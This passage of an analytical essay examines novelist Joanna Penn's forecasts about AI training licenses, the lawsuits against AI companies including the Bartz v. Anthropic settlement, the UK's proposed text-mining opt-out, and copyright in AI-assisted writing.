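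The law professor Matthew Sag argued in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025) that licensing works only with large, concentrated rights-holders and can't supply as much text as the best models need. He is probably right about the internet as a whole, but books are easier to license because there are far fewer of them than web pages and most have an identifiable owner. A pool like Penn's would let small rights-holders act as one large one, though it would still need a buyer.

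### Wright's advice on contracts

When Penn raised Created by Humans with Alicia Wright on The Creative Penn in January 2025, she neither recommended it nor said whether she would sign up. She asked what authors should look for in a contract. Wright's advice was to:

- find out what kind of model the company will train, and ask for more if it could produce competing books;
- exclude sequels and other derivative works, and forbid sublicensing unless it brings extra payment;
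- set a fairly short term, because the technology may change completely in five or ten years;
- cap how much of the book can appear in any one output, perhaps at 2%;
- secure a right to inspect how the company uses the book, and to cancel if it breaks the agreement.

This is sensible, though a lone novelist is unlikely to get all of it from a company the size of Microsoft. Some of it also conflicts with what is on offer, since Wright would avoid a perpetual training license. Even a three-year license should say whether the company may keep selling a model trained on the book after the term ends, because the company can delete its copy but can't easily remove the book's effect on a finished model.

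### Two reasons to sell quickly

Wright's main advice to authors who get an offer was to "jump on that." If the courts decided that training is fair use, companies could train on books without a license and the offers might stop.

Such a ruling would lower the price of licenses without making them worthless. A company that can lawfully buy a used paperback, scan it and train on it won't pay thousands of dollars for permission alone. It might still pay for a clean digital file, or for the right to quote and adapt the book in its outputs.

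Penn also raised the issue of synthetic data, which she called "almost" a "burning platform," meaning that authors might have to act before AI companies stopped needing their books. In 2020 she had thought of synthetic data as something authors could sell, but by 2025 she worried that the companies could make their own.

AI companies can train on synthetic data instead, but it works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. No program can reliably detect whether a chapter is moving, so human novels may stay useful for longer. Synthetic text also can't replace a particular book when a reader asks what that book says, a use that reference licenses cover. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is already becoming less common in publishers' deals. Authors who want to sell to AI companies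 may therefore do better by licensing their books for reference, which suits Penn's nonfiction more than her thrillers.

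## Lawsuits against AI companies and the reform of copyright law

In January 2023, some of Penn's listeners emailed her to suggest that the first lawsuits over training would end generative AI in its early stages. Three artists had sued the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DreamUp. Getty Images was suing Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. Programmers were suing Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI because Copilot, a coding assistant, sometimes reproduced long stretches of code without the credit the code's licenses required.

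Penn said that none of the lawsuits "are intended to shut down generative AI tools." She thought the plaintiffs wanted fair payment and that AI development would continue whoever won.

She had some grounds for this. Sarah Andersen, one of the artists, had said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that they wanted companies to ask before using a picture, give credit and pay, and that they weren't trying to shut the technology down. Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, had told *The Verge* that he wasn't seeking damages or a halt to AI art. He compared the situation to Napster, the illegal music service popular before the record labels struck licensing deals.

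That March, Kathryn Goldman told Penn on The Creative Penn that Getty was asking for all versions of Stable Diffusion to be destroyed. Getty had filed its US complaint on February 3, shortly after Penn recorded her January comments. The demand covered versions trained on Getty's pictures without permission, so Stability could still have built a new one from licensed images.

Penn answered that somebody would build another model, and that Stable Diffusion was already running on people's phones. Goldman also doubted that anyone could destroy every copy. Goldman's doubt is justified for Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, but Midjourney runs on its company's own servers, so a court could shut it down far more easily. Penn was right that the cases wouldn't end generative AI, but they could have ended particular products, including one she relied on.

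### Penn's forecasts

In the same January episode, Penn predicted:

- a settlement that would create a fund for artists able to prove they had lost out;
- new legislation to let AI companies license work for training, unless training came to count as fair use;
- an opt-out for anyone who didn't want their work used in training data or as a prompt.

Ross and Penn returned to the lawsuits in *AI for Authors Update* in June 2023. Penn described them as a fight between "big tech and big content." She expected large payouts to companies such as the *New York Times* or Penguin Random House, if they could prove how much of a model's data was theirs. She said her own share of the data would be so tiny that "I certainly don't expect a pay-out."

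The artists she had been talking about are still waiting for the main hearing in their case. It is now due on September 29, 2027, more than four and a half years after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The first big settlement went to authors and publishers.

### The Anthropic settlement

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for using their books without permission. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded about seven million copies from LibGen and another shadow library, Pirate Library Mirror.

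In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train Claude on books and to scan books it had bought, but not to download pirated copies for a permanent library. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* describes the training ruling more narrowly, as covering only books that a company acquired legally. The Guild also notes that Alsup later let the three authors who sued represent other rights-holders only on the piracy claim, so his ruling on training applies only to those three.

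Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion that September, even though it had won on the question of training, because damages under US law could have been far higher. For books registered in time, a court can award damages without proof of loss, usually from $750 per work up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The final list had 482,460 works, so Anthropic could have owed between about $360 million and $72 billion.

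Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* reports that rights-holders claimed for 440,490 of those works, or 91%. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, and cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that this left $3,127 per work. Three appeals followed, two from law firms seeking payment and one from an author who objected to the size of the awards and the exclusion of unregistered books.

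Payments have started anyway. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced a first installment of about 70% for the week of November 23. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, put the installment at $2,203.56 per work. The rest will be paid after Anthropic's final deposit, which is due by September 2027.

Penn was right to expect a settlement fund, but nobody had to prove damages to get money from it. Instead, a book had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

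That rule shut out many self-publishers, especially outside the US, where authors rarely have a reason to register. Goldman had told Penn in 2023 that creators everywhere learn they don't need to register, and called this "the biggest lie in copyright." Penn replied, "We all have to learn new things." By then it was too late for much of their backlists, because Anthropic had finished downloading by August 2022. A thriller published in 2019 and registered the week the interview came out would have earned its author nothing.

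Penn's June 2023 forecast was half right, in that publishers with long lists did very well. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles in the settlement, which would bring it about $21 million at $1,500 each. But a self-published author who owns all the rights keeps the whole award, while an author with a publisher normally gets half. A self-published author with twenty qualifying novels would receive more than $60,000.

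Penn wrongly assumed that the money would be divided according to each owner's share of the training data, as in her own licensing plan. Because the claim was about pirated copies, a short book earns as much as a long one.

### Is training now part of fair use?

Alicia Wright had predicted in January 2025 that US courts would find training to be fair use, and the first rulings on generative AI mostly matched her prediction. Alsup compared Claude with a reader who hopes to become a writer, much as Penn had compared a model with her own mind in 2020. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same California district, ruled for Meta, which had also trained on books from LibGen. But he did so because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought such training would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books.

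Many authors misunderstood the Anthropic ruling. The plaintiffs' central claim was that the training infringed their copyright, but Ross, in *What the First AI Copyright Ruling Means for Authors*, told ALLi's members that they hadn't claimed this. They hadn't claimed that Claude's answers copied their books, and Alsup said that such a claim would have made it a different case. An independent author who relied on Ross's account might wrongly conclude that nobody had tested the main complaint about training.

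On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence, an AI company, to train a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a rival research service. The judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the decision doesn't settle whether training on novels is fair use. It does suggest that authors have a better chance if they can show that a model competes directly with their books. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the Anthropic settlement have filed their own lawsuits.

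The British courts haven't decided the matter either. During the UK trial, Getty dropped its main complaint about training because it couldn't show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy, but the High Court rejected this in November 2025, finding that the model didn't store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a limited trademark claim, because some generated images carried versions of its watermark. Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty was taking its copyright claim to the Court of Appeal.

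Penn's alternative prediction was that the law would change to allow licensing, but that change wasn't really necessary because copyright owners can already license any kind of copying. HarperCollins did so for AI training without new legislation. Lawmakers can, however, change whether an AI company needs a license.

### Authors' voices and international copyright

Penn has wanted authors to take part in that decision since at least 2020, when she and Orna Ross prepared their submissions to the World Intellectual Property Organization and the UK government. On The Creative Penn that December, she listed some of the questions they had faced:

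- Should copyright cover works that an AI produces by itself, or should the law require a human creator?
- Should training on copyrighted works without permission count as infringement?
- If it does, how would that affect the development of AI and the free flow of data?

Penn admitted that the two of them had found it "a challenge wrapping our creative brains around this area." She complained that most author organizations and publishers had shown little interest. She urged listeners to find out what their own governments were doing, warning that "stronger voices will dominate" if creators stayed away.

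In January 2023 Penn mentioned a UK submission that she and ALLi had made "last year," presumably to the consultation that closed in January 2022. She thought the government was clearly trying in its papers to balance payment for creators against support for AI companies.

In June 2022 ministers announced a much less balanced plan, which would let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, including commercial AI training. Authors could not have opted out or charged for a license. The creative industries protested, and on February 1, 2023, less than a week after Penn's recording, a minister told Parliament that the plan would not go ahead. The reversal is good evidence for her view that creators should take part, though the music companies and large publishers probably had more influence than two novelists did.

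Penn's hope for international copyright is harder to fulfill. She argued in 2020 that separate national systems "make no sense" for people who publish around the world with a few clicks, but conceded that a single system would be "incredibly difficult to manage." Countries already protect one another's authors under the 1886 Berne Convention, and they can't make that protection depend on registration. But each country sets its own exceptions and remedies, so the US could still require registration for the damages behind the Anthropic settlement.

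A common rule on remedies would therefore have helped British self-publishers, but a common rule on training might not. Japan has allowed most copying for AI training since 2019, and the US might allow much the same through fair use. If governments agreed on a rule like Japan's, copyright would be uniform, but authors would have very little to license. Penn asked for one system but didn't say what should happen if that system was bad for authors.

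### The UK's plan for an opt-out

The UK government tried again in December 2024 with a consultation on four options. It could leave the law alone, require a license in all cases, allow data mining with no opt-out, or allow it unless the rights-holder opted out (DLA Piper, 2026). Ministers preferred the last option, with rules to make AI companies more open about their data.

Penn brought this up with Wright on The Creative Penn in mid-January 2025, just after the government published its wider plan for AI. She said ministers were "almost pushing for an exception around data training," which she found "really interesting." She explained their argument that strict copyright rules hold back innovation and connected it with Wright's account of fair use, adding that "we don't want to stifle that." She didn't say whether she supported the exception or how it might affect her idea of licensing.

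In practice, the exception would badly weaken Penn's licensing plan. The two can coexist in principle, since an author who opts out keeps the right to refuse and can then offer a license. But suppose that in the pool of 100 thriller writers who contribute a million words each, 60 never opt out, perhaps because they haven't heard of the rule. An AI company can then train on 60 million words of thrillers without paying, and it has little reason to pay the other 40 writers for similar work.

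If Penn did nothing, her books could go into the models, as she wants, but she wouldn't be paid. If she opted out, she could ask for money, but the companies might decide to do without her books. The government could reduce this problem by treating everyone who joins a collective license as having opted out. Even then, authors who hadn't joined one would be giving their work away by default.

This is presumably why ALLi doesn't share Penn's apparent ease with an opt-out. Ross said in June 2025 that ALLi wanted an opt-in system, with AI companies paying through a collecting society. Penn had told Ross two years earlier, "I'm happy to license my data, just come and pay for it," which fits an opt-in much better than an opt-out.

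The UK government dropped its preference for the opt-out in March 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reported that only 3% of the more than 10,000 people who responded had backed it. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option." The law firm Osborne Clarke noted that all four options remained open, so ministers could still revive the opt-out.

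Little has happened since then. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked for a law requiring companies to disclose which copyrighted works they have used in training. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, wrote to a minister asking who was now responsible for the subject and what the government was doing to help independent creators license their work. She pointed out in the letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), that ministers had not yet said what they would regulate.

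When Penn forecast an opt-out, the European Union already had one. A 2019 directive lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights-holder has reserved that right. Australia may follow, according to a leaked plan reported in International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). The US has no such law, although some AI companies let websites block their crawlers.

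### Who owns AI-assisted work?

Penn also has to worry about copyright in what she makes with AI. In January 2023 she told authors that their "creative direction," voice and taste mattered more than ever. That June she added that authorship "doesn't necessarily mean generating a ton of words."

US officials accept this only up to a point. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office told applicants to disclose AI-generated material and explain what the human had contributed. It likened prompts to the instructions given to a commissioned artist, who would normally be the author of the resulting picture. In January 2025 it concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Someone who only directs the machine therefore doesn't hold copyright in the result, but a writer can hold copyright in her edits and in the way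 she selects and arranges the material.

Penn asked Goldman what percentage of a work had to be human. Goldman replied that copyright has never worked by percentages, and both of them found the official wording "squishy." That wording is especially awkward for Penn's way of working. While editing her novella *Catacomb* in June 2023, she couldn't tell whether she or ChatGPT had written some of the lines, and an author in that position can hardly tell the Copyright Office exactly which parts are hers.

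Penn told the thriller writer Nick Thacker, in a 2023 episode of The Creative Penn, that she was saving her prompts, drafts and edits as evidence of authorship. Thacker objected that people could fake screenshots and prompts. That's true, but a long series of dated drafts is harder to fake than a screenshot, and would probably help if anyone challenged her authorship.

Penn told Ross that she claimed no copyright in her Midjourney images because they were "a one-click output." That fits the American rule. In Britain she may have owned the copyright, because section 9(3) of the 1988 Act protects computer-generated works for 50 years. Lawyers disagree about whether the legal author would be Penn or Midjourney, and whether such an image is original enough to qualify.

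The American rule on AI authorship looks settled for now. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, reported that the Supreme Court declined in March 2026 to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. The case leaves open how much a person must edit AI output to claim copyright, which is the question that matters to Penn.

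Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright* reports that the UK government has said it will remove the special protection for computer-generated works, while Osborne Clarke expects it to gather more information first. Removing it would affect Penn's unedited Midjourney pictures much more than her novels, because ordinary copyright would still protect whatever she wrote or substantially rewrote herself.
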